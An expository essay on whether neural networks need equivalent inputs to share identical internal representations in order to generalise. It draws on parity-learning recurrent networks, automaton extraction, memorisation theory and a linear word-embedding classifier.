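# Must a neural network represent equivalent inputs identically in order to generalise?

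## The question and the terms it turns on

In a parity task, a neural network must decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. The strings 1100 and 1111 both contain an even number, so they need the same answer. A network that has learned the task turns each string into a list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. Researchers disagree about whether the network must turn both strings into the same list.

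Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023), in *Feature Collapse*, use patches of grass to illustrate the intuition in favour of identical representation. The patches differ pixel by pixel, but a network that gives many of them the same internal description has, in an ordinary sense, learned the concept of grass. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that a small linear network can produce the same behaviour with almost any arrangement of internal descriptions. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns what training tends to produce and the second concerns what is possible at all. Much of the remaining confusion arises because authors use "same", "generalise" and "memorise" to mean different things.

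### Networks, vectors and data

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list on. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole chain as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. The representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ is whatever the chain has computed by that point:

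$$h^{(l)}(x) = (f^{(l)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)})(x).$$

The representation of an input at a given layer is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. When the input is a sequence, the network computes a vector at each position as well, so "the representation of 1100" is ambiguous unless the layer and position are specified. In a plain chain, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, two inputs with different vectors at an early layer can have the same vector at a later one. Their vectors are then identical at every layer after that.

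Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. If the vectors of two inputs move to the same point during training, the inputs have merged. A network generalises to the extent that it gets held-out data right, meaning examples that researchers kept out of training. The choice of held-out examples determines which kind of generalisation is tested. Suppose the training set is a random half of all strings of up to ten symbols. Success on the other half is generalisation within the training distribution, while success on strings of a hundred symbols is generalisation beyond it. A network that had learned a collection of rules fitted to short strings could pass the first test and fail the second.

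### Equivalent for which task?

Two inputs are equivalent when the task never requires the network to treat them differently, either as they stand or after the same continuation is added to both. In the parity task, the network classifies strings by whether they contain an even or odd number of 1s. The strings 1100 and 1111 are equivalent in this task because both are even, and they still match in parity after any string is appended to both. For example, appending a 1 makes both odd. Every string therefore belongs to one of two classes, even or odd.

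If the task is instead "is the number of ones divisible by four?", 1100 and 1111 need different answers, because 1100 has two ones and 1111 has four. Equivalence is always relative to a task. Laurent and colleagues apply the same condition to their grass example, in which patches play the same role only within a particular task.

The words "after any continuation" matter because two strings can get the same answer now but different answers once the same symbols are added to both. On the divisible-by-four task, 1 and 11 both get "no". If 11 is appended to each, the first string has three ones and still gets "no", while the second has four and gets "yes", so 1 and 11 are not equivalent.

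When outcomes are uncertain, inputs are equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities, rather than the same answer. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), which deals with models that predict an environment's next observations, puts two histories in the same "causal state" when the probabilities of future observations are the same after either one, under every future input. This condition is harder to meet when the environment allows more future inputs, because more futures have to match. It is easiest to meet in a task with no continuations, such as giving a photograph a single label, where any two photographs that need the same label are equivalent.

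### Same answer, same future, same vector

Three claims about a pair of equivalent inputs $u$ and $v$ are easy to run together:

- Same answer: the network's outputs for $u$ and $v$ agree.
- Same future: for every continuation $w$, including the empty one, its outputs for $uw$ and $vw$ agree.
- Same vector: $h(u) = h(v)$ at a stated layer and position.

A network that solves parity at every length must satisfy "same future", because the correct answers do. Correct answers alone don't establish "same vector", which is a claim about the network's internal representations.

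A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a single vector forward. At each step it computes $h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and outputs $y_t = f_y(h_t)$. If two strings $u$ and $v$ produce the same vector, so that $h(u) = h(v)$, the network gives the same output for both. If the same symbols then follow each string, the later vectors and outputs also match. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) rely on this argument in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* when they count two strings with the same vector as one state. Their recurrent network learned parity by merging its states.

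The argument holds only if the network reads nothing but that vector. A transformer, the design behind current language models, also reads the vectors of earlier positions. Two prompts can therefore have the same vector at the last position of some layer and still produce different outputs a few words later.

A machine can generalise without representing equivalent inputs identically. For example, it can determine whether a string has an even number of ones by counting them modulo four and outputting "even" when the count is 0 or 2. This gives the right answer for strings of every length. But 1100 leaves the machine in state 2 and 1111 leaves it in state 0, and appending the same string to both never brings them to the same state, because their counts always differ by two. States 0 and 2 are redundant, meaning that they are distinct but lead to the same outputs whatever input follows. A machine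 with two states would do the same job.

This also applies beyond counters. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* notes that no two causal states have the same distribution of futures, but that states in general can share one. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), which studies models that predict how a computer's screen will respond to an action, proves that a fixed summary of the history allows perfect one-step prediction only if the summary and the current screen together determine which equivalence class the history belongs to. The summary may keep any amount of further history.

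In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, pressure towards small weights favours merging equivalent inputs into one hidden vector, although accuracy does not depend on it. Such a network computes $h = W_1 x$ and then $y = W_2 h$. Suppose the inputs vary along a direction that has no bearing on the target. If $W_1$ copies that direction into the hidden layer and $W_2$ ignores or cancels it, equivalent inputs have different hidden vectors but equal outputs. If $W_1$ drops the direction, their hidden vectors are equal too. Both kinds of solution reach the minimum error, but the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights always drop the direction.

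### How close counts as the same?

Merging is exact when the distance between two vectors is zero, and approximate when it is below a stated tolerance. Researchers nearly always measure approximate merging, since training stops after finitely many steps. Van Rossem and Saxe, for instance, treat two vectors as one state when the distance between them is below a small number $\epsilon$.

The step-by-step argument for recurrent networks requires equivalent inputs to have equal representations, and it can fail if they are only close. If each step can stretch distances by ten per cent, a gap of 0.001 can grow to almost 14 after a hundred symbols. If each step shrinks distances, the gap is harmless, so its size alone does not determine whether it matters.

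The distance between two hidden vectors does not, by itself, show whether the gap between them is small. In a two-layer linear network, dividing every weight in $W_1$ by a thousand and multiplying every weight in $W_2$ by a thousand leaves every output unchanged, but two hidden vectors that were 5 apart are now 0.005 apart.

The usual remedy is to divide the average squared distance of examples from the mean of their own class by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, so that a uniform rescaling cancels out. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses this ratio, following earlier work by Papyan, Han and Donoho.

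Uneven rescaling can change the ratio of the distance between equivalent inputs to the distance between inputs the task tells apart. Klabunde and colleagues discuss invertible linear transformations, which can stretch some directions more than others, and which a linear layer directly afterwards can undo. If such a transformation stretches only the direction along which equivalent inputs differ, and the next layer compensates, the ratio rises but the network's behaviour stays the same. Exact merging is unaffected, because a distance of zero stays zero under any such transformation. To assess approximate merging, one would want to know the tolerance, the distance between inputs the task tells apart, and preferably whether the later layers respond to the remaining difference.

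### Merging is not the opposite of memorising

It is tempting to think that a network either merges its inputs, and so has a rule, or memorises them one at a time. But merging concerns where vectors lie, and memorisation concerns how a prediction came about. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a training label as a difference between two probabilities:

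$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i].$$

Here $S$ is the training set and $f$ the network that results. A value near 1 means that training gets example $i$ right only when example $i$ is in the set. Hidden vectors do not come into the definition, so it leaves all four of these combinations open:

| | New equivalent inputs handled correctly | New equivalent inputs handled wrongly |
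|---|---|---|
| **Training examples merged** | Every string, old or new, goes to one of two points, the right one for its parity. | Each training string goes to the point for its answer by lookup; a new string goes to either point at random. |
| **Training examples not merged** | The vector holds a running parity bit and, beside it, a record of the whole string. | Each training string has its own entry in a lookup table; a new string gets a guess. |

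The top left cell is benign merging, which joins only equivalent inputs and extends to equivalent inputs that were absent from training. The top right cell challenges the view that merging is a sign of understanding. Hui and colleagues point out that a classifier can be built to group its training examples into perfect clusters, one for each class, yet give random answers to new inputs.

Memorisation can even help with new inputs. Suppose a collection of bird photographs contains one picture of an uncommon species, and nothing else in the collection reveals its label. A network that memorises the label may label the next picture of that species correctly. Feldman argues that no learner can tell from one picture whether it shows an uncommon species that will appear again or an oddity that will not, so the best policy is to memorise both. In his example, a learner receives 50,000 samples drawn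 from 50,000 items whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If it fails to fit the items that appear only once in the sample, its accuracy is about seven percentage points below the best possible.

However, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists studies that link memorisation in language models to worse generalisation, particularly in logic, mathematics and coding. This may be mostly because those subjects have rules to find. Memorisation does harm when it replaces a rule that would have worked on new inputs, as a lookup table for parity does. Memorising the label of a rare bird doesn't replace any such rule.

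"Benign" means different things in "benign memorisation" and "benign merging". *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) calls memorisation benign when a network fits random labels perfectly and its earlier layers still become more useful for the true labels than they were before training. Benign merging concerns which inputs the network maps to the same point.

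The table covers only equivalent inputs, so it also leaves out over-merging, in which a network represents identically inputs that the task, or a later task, needs to tell apart. A network trained on parity may send 1100 and 1111 to a single point without losing accuracy on parity. Suppose the later task is to decide whether the number of ones is divisible by four. Anything computed from that point alone is the same for both strings, so one of the two answers must be wrong, and retraining the output layer can't fix it. An earlier layer may still hold the information, or retraining the earlier layers may restore it.

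### Necessary, sufficient, desirable

If identical representations were necessary, no network could generalise without them. Taken literally, this claim is false, because a network that keeps a parity bit alongside a record of its input represents every string differently and, given unlimited precision, never makes an error. A machine with finitely many states must merge some strings, since there are infinitely many of them, but the counter modulo four shows that it can still keep many equivalent strings apart. A more interesting question is whether networks trained with a given architecture, training method and amount of data generalise only by merging equivalent inputs. Testing this requires preventing the merging and checking whether the network still generalises, because the two could occur together without merging being necessary.

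Whether merging is sufficient depends on which inputs are merged. Merging the training examples is not sufficient, as the clusters with random answers show. It is still not sufficient if new inputs also land exactly on the training clusters, because they may land on the wrong ones. If every new input lands on the correct cluster, good performance does follow, but this condition is nearly a restatement of success. Hui and colleagues add that a network meeting this condition for training sets of every size would have to be an ideal classifier after ten examples.

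Merging equivalent inputs could be unnecessary and still desirable. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about such a case. A network turns images into vectors, and someone later fits a linear classifier to those vectors for a new task, using a few labelled examples. All the tasks respect one equivalence relation, meaning that equivalent images always have the same label. A perfect classifier can exist even if equivalent images have different vectors, provided that a linear rule can pick out the equivalence classes and the space has enough dimensions. But achieving the lowest worst-case error from few labels requires equivalent images to share a vector exactly, so that a classifier that gets one member of a class right gets them all right. Otherwise, it can fit the labelled image and still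 misclassify others in the same class. The guarantee covers only tasks that respect the equivalence, so the case for merging depends on knowing in advance which distinctions no task will need.

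## A recurrent network that learns parity by merging its states

Van Rossem and Saxe used gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to train a small recurrent network on parity. The training strings had at most ten symbols, but the network gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000. Training did not reward this, since a network that failed at the eleventh symbol would have scored just as well. Their explanation is that training moved equivalent strings to the same hidden vector until only finitely many vectors were left, after which a longer string could not produce a new one.

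### The network and its training set

The network has one recurrent layer of 100 units and a linear output layer. At each symbol it computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t + c,$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The correct output is 0 for even and 1 for odd. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols, and the network has more than 10,000 weights, so it has room to store the answers one by one.

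Van Rossem and Saxe trained the network to minimise squared error, with no penalty on large weights. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, a pressure towards small weights favoured merging. Without that pressure in the loss, any merging here has to come from gradient descent itself and from the initial weights, which were small, at a tenth of the size that a standard recipe prescribes.

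### Reading an automaton off the hidden vectors

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. It begins in a start state, and each symbol it reads either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, write such a machine as $(Q, \Sigma, q_{\text{init}}, \delta, F)$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ the set of symbols, $q_{\text{init}}$ the start state, $\delta$ the function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and $F$ the set of states whose output is 1. Parity needs two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

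To extract an automaton from their network, van Rossem and Saxe ran every training string through it and treated the resulting hidden vector as a state. If the network reads a 0 after the string 1, it arrives at the vector for 10, so the automaton has an arrow labelled 0 from the state for 1 to the state for 10. Each state's output is the network's output at that vector, rounded to 0 or 1. Two vectors count as the same state if they are less than one per cent of the hidden vectors' standard deviation apart.

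If no two strings share a state, the automaton is a tree, with two branches at the start, four after the next symbol, and so on. Each merger redirects an arrow to a state that already exists. Once all the arrows lead to existing states, the automaton gives an output for strings of any length.

"Merging" can also refer to an operation that analysts later perform on an automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use it to extract the automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe apply Hopcroft's algorithm, which joins redundant states, to obtain the smallest equivalent machine. Their step simplifies the automaton without changing the network's hidden vectors, so whether the network represents equivalent strings identically depends on the states counted before that step.

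Treating vectors within a tolerance of each other as one state could be misleading. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) describes how coarse measurement can make a network look like a finite machine when it is sensitive to small differences in its starting point. Two vectors that count as one state may then drift apart over later symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe did not check for drift directly, but the accuracy at length 10,000 is good indirect evidence against it, because if small gaps grew until they changed the output, errors would appear long before then. The vectors might also all shrink together until they lie within the tolerance. Van Rossem and Saxe checked for this and found that the average distance between vectors never fell during training.

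The network can do this without exact equality. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a recurrent network can reliably represent each state of an automaton as a region of its hidden space, as long as each symbol maps one region into another. They also describe networks that learn languages no finite automaton can recognise. For example, checking that a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's requires unlimited counting, so a network that generalised perfectly on this task could not reduce its vectors to a finite set.

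### Why training pulls equivalent strings together

Thousands of vectors in a 100-dimensional space would be unlikely to merge by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to continuity, meaning that a small change in a hidden vector makes only a small change in the output. Suppose two strings have nearby vectors and need the same output, but the network gets one right and the other wrong. Gradient descent corrects the wrong one partly by changing the output map around its vector and partly by moving that vector towards the other string's.

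To make this precise, they replace the network with a simpler model of two strings, whose hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ can move freely. For each of the $N$ continuations that follow both strings in the training set, a smooth map takes the hidden vector to the output after that continuation. Since the two vectors are close, the model approximates each map as linear between them.

Let $d$ be the squared distance between the vectors. For each continuation, take the squared difference between the two outputs and divide it by $d$; let $s$ be the average of these values. So $s$ measures how steep the maps are between the two vectors. If the strings need equal outputs after every continuation, training has to remove the output differences, and it can do so by bringing either $d$ or $s$ to zero. In the model both shrink together, and their rates are tied:

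$$s - \frac{\tau_h}{N\tau_y}\, d = \text{constant},$$

where $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the vectors and the maps. This makes it a race. If the distance runs out first, the vectors merge. If the steepness runs out first, the outputs already agree, nothing pushes the vectors any closer, and they stay apart.

Merging becomes more likely with more continuations because the loss is averaged over all $N$ of them. Each map receives only $1/N$ of the correction, whereas the two vectors receive corrections from every continuation, so the maps flatten more slowly relative to the movement of the vectors.

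The model also covers pairs that need different outputs. Write $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ for the correct outputs after continuation $i$. The squared distance at the end of training is

$$d_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B},$$

$$A = d(0) - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\, s(0), \qquad B = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\big\langle \|y^*_{2,i} - y^*_{1,i}\|^2 \big\rangle_i .$$

If the correct outputs differ after at least one continuation, $B$ is positive and so is the final distance, whatever the value of $A$. If the outputs agree after every continuation, $B$ is zero, and the final squared distance is $A$ when $A$ is positive and zero when $A$ is negative. For example, if $d(0)$ is 0.04 and the second term of $A$ is 0.01, the vectors end with a squared distance of 0.03. If the second term is 0.06 instead, the vectors merge. Their distance then decays towards zero without reaching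 it in finite time, which is one reason to use a tolerance when measuring mergers.

Initial weight scale enters through the starting values. Suppose that each recurrent step, before training, shrinks distances by a factor $G$ below 1. Long strings then start out close together. With $m$ the length of the shorter string and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation, van Rossem and Saxe estimate that $d(0)$ scales with $G^m$ and $s(0)$ with $G^n$, and the condition for an agreeing pair to merge becomes

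$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture. The empty continuation counts, so $n$ is zero here and the right-hand side is $N/G^m$. Merging therefore requires enough data, small enough initial weights and long enough strings. The last requirement has a complication. Within a training set that stops at length ten, a longer string has fewer continuations, and $N$ roughly halves with each extra symbol. By this estimate, longer strings merge more easily only if $G$ is below about one half.

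This deliberately crude model lets each vector and map change independently, although in the real network they all depend on the same weights. It also leaves out noise and every influence from other strings. The linear approximation holds reasonably well for pairs that merged, since the first neglected term was at least ten times smaller than the linear one. Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar behaviour when they changed the activation function to a hyperbolic tangent, and noisier but similar behaviour when they put a jump in the output map. In a transformer, they found merging in the attention patterns but not in the hidden vectors.

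### The network builds a tree before it merges

Extracting an automaton after each pass through the data shows how the solution develops. At first, the small random weights produce few distinct states and arbitrary outputs. The states then spread out into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string, so the network has memorised the strings as a lookup table would. About when the training error reaches zero, the branches begin to merge, and the error on longer strings drops suddenly at all lengths at once.

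The two-string model explains the merging but not the tree, because in its basic form an agreeing pair only moves closer. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore allow the two vectors to learn at different speeds. The network applies its recurrent weights once per symbol, and gradient descent adds up the contributions, so the vector of a long string should move faster than that of a short one. Both vectors move in a similar direction but at different speeds, so the gap between them widens before it closes. The experiments fit this account. Pairs that differed more in length more often moved apart before merging, and the whole fall in the number of states came from agreeing pairs that first diverged and then merged.

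Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the initial weight scale. Every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on 30 strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100 per cent once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The networks that generalised had formed a finite automaton, while the others had kept their tree, a difference that could not be detected from training accuracy.

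The mechanism makes it plausible that merging caused the generalisation. In a tree, the eleventh symbol leads to a hidden vector that training never used, so the output there is unpredictable, whereas in a finite automaton it leads back to a vector with a tested output. But data and weight scale change many things about a network besides merging, and van Rossem and Saxe did not block the mergers while holding both fixed.

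There may be other ways to get the same benefit. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes failure on long inputs to "unexplored states", which are kinds of hidden state that did not occur in training. Varying a model's starting state during training exposes it to a wider range of states, and 100 training steps with this variation were enough for success on sequences of about 32,000 steps. On this account, the network has to handle the states that long inputs reach, which can be achieved by merging states so that long inputs stay among familiar ones, or by training on a wider range of them.

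### Only enough pairs have to merge

Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of strings whose vectors merged, and in every pair the two strings agreed on all possible future outputs. For parity, this is weak evidence that training merges only equivalent strings, because zero training error comes close to guaranteeing it. Two strings with the same vector get the same output, so if both outputs are correct, the strings have the same parity and are therefore equivalent.

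The training set contains 1,045,506 pairs with the same parity. If the 103,460 mergers all come from one network, only about a tenth of the pairs that could have merged did. The extracted automaton therefore has far more states than the two parity needs, and Hopcroft's algorithm reduces it to those two.

A small machine shows why the surplus does no harm. Suppose that the start state and the strings 0 and 1 keep their own vectors, while all longer strings go to one of two points:

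| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | "0" | "1" |
| "0" | 0 | Even | Odd |
| "1" | 1 | Odd | Even |
| Even | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

The start state and the states "0" and "Even" are redundant. This machine represents the empty string, 0 and 00 in three different ways, even though they are equivalent, and it is still right on strings of every length.

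Van Rossem and Saxe state that full generalisation doesn't require all agreeing pairs to merge, only enough of them to make the automaton finite. For parity, enough pairs have merged if every ten-symbol string shares a vector with some shorter string. If all the training outputs are also correct, the network is correct at every length. An eleventh symbol has the same effect after the long string as after the shorter one, where training has already covered it, and the same argument applies to each later symbol. The vectors for the shorter strings can be any distance apart.

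The merging condition predicts that the redundant states should be those of short strings. Few recurrent steps have shrunk the distance between their vectors, so they start out far apart and should merge last. In the experiment, pairs merged only if the shorter string had at least a certain length. Even beyond that length, some agreeing pairs stayed separate, possibly because their vectors never came close enough to attract each other.

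### When the training strings are too short

In parity, two strings that need the same answer are always equivalent. In the divisible-by-four task they need not be, as 1 and 11 showed. Let the output be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with zero counting as divisible. Whether the training set reveals the difference between 1 and 11 depends on its longest strings:

| Continuation | After 1 | Correct output | After 11 | Correct output |
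|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 111 | 0 |
| 11 | 111 | 0 | 1111 | 1 |

If training stops at length three, only the first three continuations are available for both strings, and the two strings have the same correct output after each. So $B$ is zero in the formula for the final distance. Given small weights and enough data, 1 and 11 can merge under the formula as if they were equivalent.

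That would be over-merging, and it would not show up in the training error. Among strings of up to three symbols, only those with no 1s have 1 as the correct output. A two-state machine that records whether a 1 has appeared therefore fits the whole training set, but it gives the wrong answer on 1111. Adding the strings of length four to the training set makes $B$ positive for this pair, so the two vectors can no longer merge.

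Van Rossem and Saxe state that, in general, it is enough to train on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, since such strings reach every state. For divisibility by four, this means training on strings up to length four, but that is not enough.

A machine that counts ones modulo four, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, can have a fault and still get all the training strings right. In this example, its single fault is that reading a 0 in state 3 sends it to state 1 instead of leaving it in state 3. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 1110 triggers the fault, and the machine still gives the correct output, 0, because state 1 also outputs 0. On 11101, which contains four ones, it ends in state 2 and outputs 0 when the answer is 1. The merging condition permits this fault, which amounts to merging 1110 with 1, because the only continuation those two strings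 share in the training set is the empty one, and their outputs agree there.

The argument from reachability fails because the training strings must do more than reach every state. They must also cross every arrow and then continue long enough to show which state it leads to.

If two automata with $m$ and $n$ states differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most $m+n-2$. Bordais and Neider call this a folk result and show that no smaller bound holds in general. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, derive it from the usual algorithm for minimising automata. The derivation pools the states of both automata and groups them by behaviour. The empty string separates the states that output 1 from those that output 0, which makes two groups. The next step, described in *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010), is to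 compare states on all continuations of up to $k$ symbols, for increasing $k$. Each increase either splits at least one group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later one will. There can be at most $m+n$ groups, so the splitting ends after at most $m+n-2$ increases.

For the four-state task, training on all strings up to length six rules out every incorrect machine with four or fewer states. Ruling out larger incorrect machines can require longer strings, and no training length is enough if the learned machine can be any size. For example, a machine that counts ones correctly up to some limit and then stops counting fits all strings up to that length but fails on longer ones. The guarantee therefore needs a bound on the number of states, excluding redundant ones, in both the task's machine and the learned machine.

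These are worst cases, and gradient descent may not produce them. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on tasks defined by random automata with one to seven states, and report results consistently similar to those for parity. In the example they display, the learned automaton matches the task's. For two seven-state machines, however, the worst-case bound is twelve symbols, more than the ten used for parity. These experiments suggest that harmful mergers are uncommon in such tasks, but they don't restore the guarantee.

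### Initial weight scale in other networks

The recurrent model builds on an earlier theory of networks that take in their whole input at once. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) considers two inputs with nearby hidden vectors and derives a formula of the same form for the final distance between those vectors. If the initial weights are large, the final distance depends on the distance between the inputs and on the random starting point. If they are small, it depends on both the inputs and the correct outputs, and it falls to zero when the outputs are equal.

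They tested this on XOR, which is parity for two bits presented together. A network with 20 layers of 500 units merged both pairs of inputs that needed the same output when its initial weights were small, but kept them separate when its initial weights were large. A two-layer network with small initial weights merged only one of the two pairs. The theory assumes a network flexible enough to behave like any smooth function, which the two-layer network apparently is not. All four possible XOR inputs were in the training set, so the experiment could test merging but not generalisation.

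Another experiment in the same paper used small images of a blurred blob, which could appear at any of 30 horizontal and 30 vertical positions. An extra input told the network which coordinate to report. With small initial weights, the hidden vectors for two blobs at the same horizontal position but different heights merged when the task was to report horizontal position, and stayed apart when it was to report height. With large initial weights, the hidden vectors kept the full two-dimensional grid of positions in both tasks. The extra input alone determined whether two such images were equivalent, and the merging seen with small weights followed the task rather than how similar the images looked.

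Evidence for a link between weight scale and generalisation has to come from other work. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained a two-layer network to classify pairs of random vectors, which they call symbols, as same or different, then tested it on new symbols. They varied "richness", which rescales the network's output and learning rate and so controls how far the hidden activations move during training, rather than the raw size of the initial weights. Small initial weights and high richness both favour representations shaped by the task, but they are different interventions.

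The richest networks came close to perfect accuracy on new symbols after training on about five, however many dimensions the symbols had. Networks whose hidden activations barely changed during training needed many more, up to a number proportional to the square of the dimension. Richer networks also did better at comparing bit patterns or geometric shapes in images. But the richest network did worst at judging whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class, and Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted.

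The solution that Tong and Pehlevan describe merges its inputs only in part. In their hand-built version, two hidden units respond to the difference between the members of a pair and two respond to their sum. When the members are the same, the difference units are exactly zero whichever symbol the pair contains, but the sum units still vary with the symbol. One "same" pair might produce the hidden vector (2, 0, 0, 0) and another (6, 0, 0, 0), and the network answers "same" to both because only the sign of its output matters. The trained rich networks developed weights with this structure, and they generalised by removing only the variation that would have interfered with the answer.

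Given enough training symbols, even networks whose activations barely moved could generalise, although training had brought equivalent pairs almost no closer together. In the recurrent experiment, the networks that kept their tree were still at chance on strings of length 100. New symbols come from the training distribution, so a network can generalise to them if its training symbols cover that distribution densely enough. Strings of length 100 fall outside that distribution, and the recurrent network has to apply its map to its own output ninety more times.

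## Words with the same role in a linear network

Van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment can't settle whether generalisation depended on merging, because they did not block merging while holding the data and the initial weights fixed. Laurent and colleagues studied a simpler network that classifies artificial sentences. In one run, it classified every test sentence correctly even though words with the same role had different vectors.

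### Sentences built from three concepts

The vocabulary contains 1,200 words, divided equally among three concepts: vegetables, dairy and meat. Each class is a sequence of 15 concepts, which might begin with dairy, vegetable, meat. To generate a sentence, Laurent and colleagues draw a random word from the concept at each position, so sentences beginning "cheese, carrot, pork" and "butter, leek, lamb" can belong to the same class. They chose 1,000 classes at random from the $3^{15}$ (about 14 million) possible sequences.

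Replacing cheese with butter never changes a sentence's class, so the two words are equivalent for this task. The labels identify classes, not concepts, so the network has to learn from the sentences which words belong together. In the last layer of image classifiers, by contrast, inputs merge when they share a label.

Each class has five training sentences, so at most five of the 400 possible words appear at each position in that class. If all words are equally common, a word in a test sentence has only about a 1 per cent chance of having appeared at the same position in its class during training. But each word appears about 62 times across all 5,000 sentences, so other classes provide evidence of what kind of word it is.

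The plain version of the network gives each word an embedding, a learned vector of 100 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. Each class $k$ also has a vector of 100 weights, $u_{k,\ell}$, for each position $\ell$. If $w_\ell$ is the embedding of the word at position $\ell$, the score for class $k$ is

$$y_k = \sum_{\ell=1}^{15} u_{k,\ell} \cdot w_\ell ,$$

and the network predicts the class with the highest score. There is no nonlinear step.

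The other version applies LayerNorm, a standard normalising step, to each embedding before computing the scores:

$$\varphi(w) = \frac{w - \text{mean}(w)}{\sigma(w)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are taken over the embedding's 100 entries. Every vector that comes out has length 10. Doubling an embedding therefore has no effect on the scores, and two embeddings that differ only in length become identical.

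Training minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay. Cross-entropy is a loss that is small when the correct class scores well above the others, and weight decay is a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. In the LayerNorm version, the penalty applies to the class weights but not to the embeddings.

### Common words get longer embeddings

Laurent and colleagues first made all the words in a concept equally common. They then used a long-tailed distribution, in which the $i$-th word of each concept has a probability proportional to $1/i$. The most common vegetable accounts for about 15 per cent of vegetable draws, and the rarest for about one in 2,600.

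| Word frequencies | Examples per class | LayerNorm | Vectors of same-role words | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | No | Nearly identical | 100% |
| Equal | 5 | Yes | Nearly identical after LayerNorm | 100% |
| Long-tailed | 5 | No | Same direction, different lengths | 45% |
| Long-tailed | 5 | Yes | Nearly identical after LayerNorm | 100% |
| Long-tailed | 500 | No | Same direction, different lengths | 100% |

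With equal frequencies, the 1,200 embeddings of the plain network gather near the three corners of an equilateral triangle, one for each concept. Their average length is 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the corners are about 2.4 apart. The embeddings for each concept therefore merge only approximately, but the gaps between them are small compared with the gaps between concepts. The class weights merge in the same way, so all the vectors $u_{k,\ell}$ for positions that require a vegetable lie close together.

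With long-tailed word frequencies, the plain network's embeddings still point in three directions, but common words have longer embeddings than rare ones because training can lengthen a word's embedding each time the word appears. Weight decay is not responsible, since the same pattern appeared when Laurent and colleagues removed it. Without weight decay, accuracy with five examples per class was still only 66 per cent.

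They conclude that it is "essential" for words with the same role to receive the same embeddings if the network is to generalise well. Their run with 500 examples per class contradicts this. The plain network reached 100 per cent on test sentences, although potato had a much longer embedding than achojcha, a rare Andean vegetable. The test still required more than recall, because even with 500 examples, the rarest vegetable is absent from any given vegetable position of a class about five times in six.

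### When unequal lengths cause errors

A short calculation shows how the network can classify correctly with embeddings of different lengths. Let $f_1, f_2, f_3$ be unit vectors pointing to the corners of the triangle. Each has inner product 1 with itself and $-1/2$ with each of the others. Suppose that each word's embedding is $r f$, where $f$ is the direction of its concept and $r$ is a positive length that depends on the word. Suppose also that the class weights have merged, so that each $u_{k,\ell}$ is $c f$, where $f$ is the direction of the concept that class $k$ requires at position $\ell$ and $c$ is a positive constant, the same for all $k$ and $\ell$.

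The correct class then gains $c r_\ell$ at every position. A competing class gains the same amount wherever its concept matches, and $-c r_\ell/2$ wherever it doesn't. The correct class therefore wins by

$$y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{other}} = \tfrac{3}{2}\, c \sum_{\ell \,\in\, \text{mismatches}} r_\ell ,$$

which is positive whatever the lengths are. Rare words reduce the margin but can't reverse the decision.

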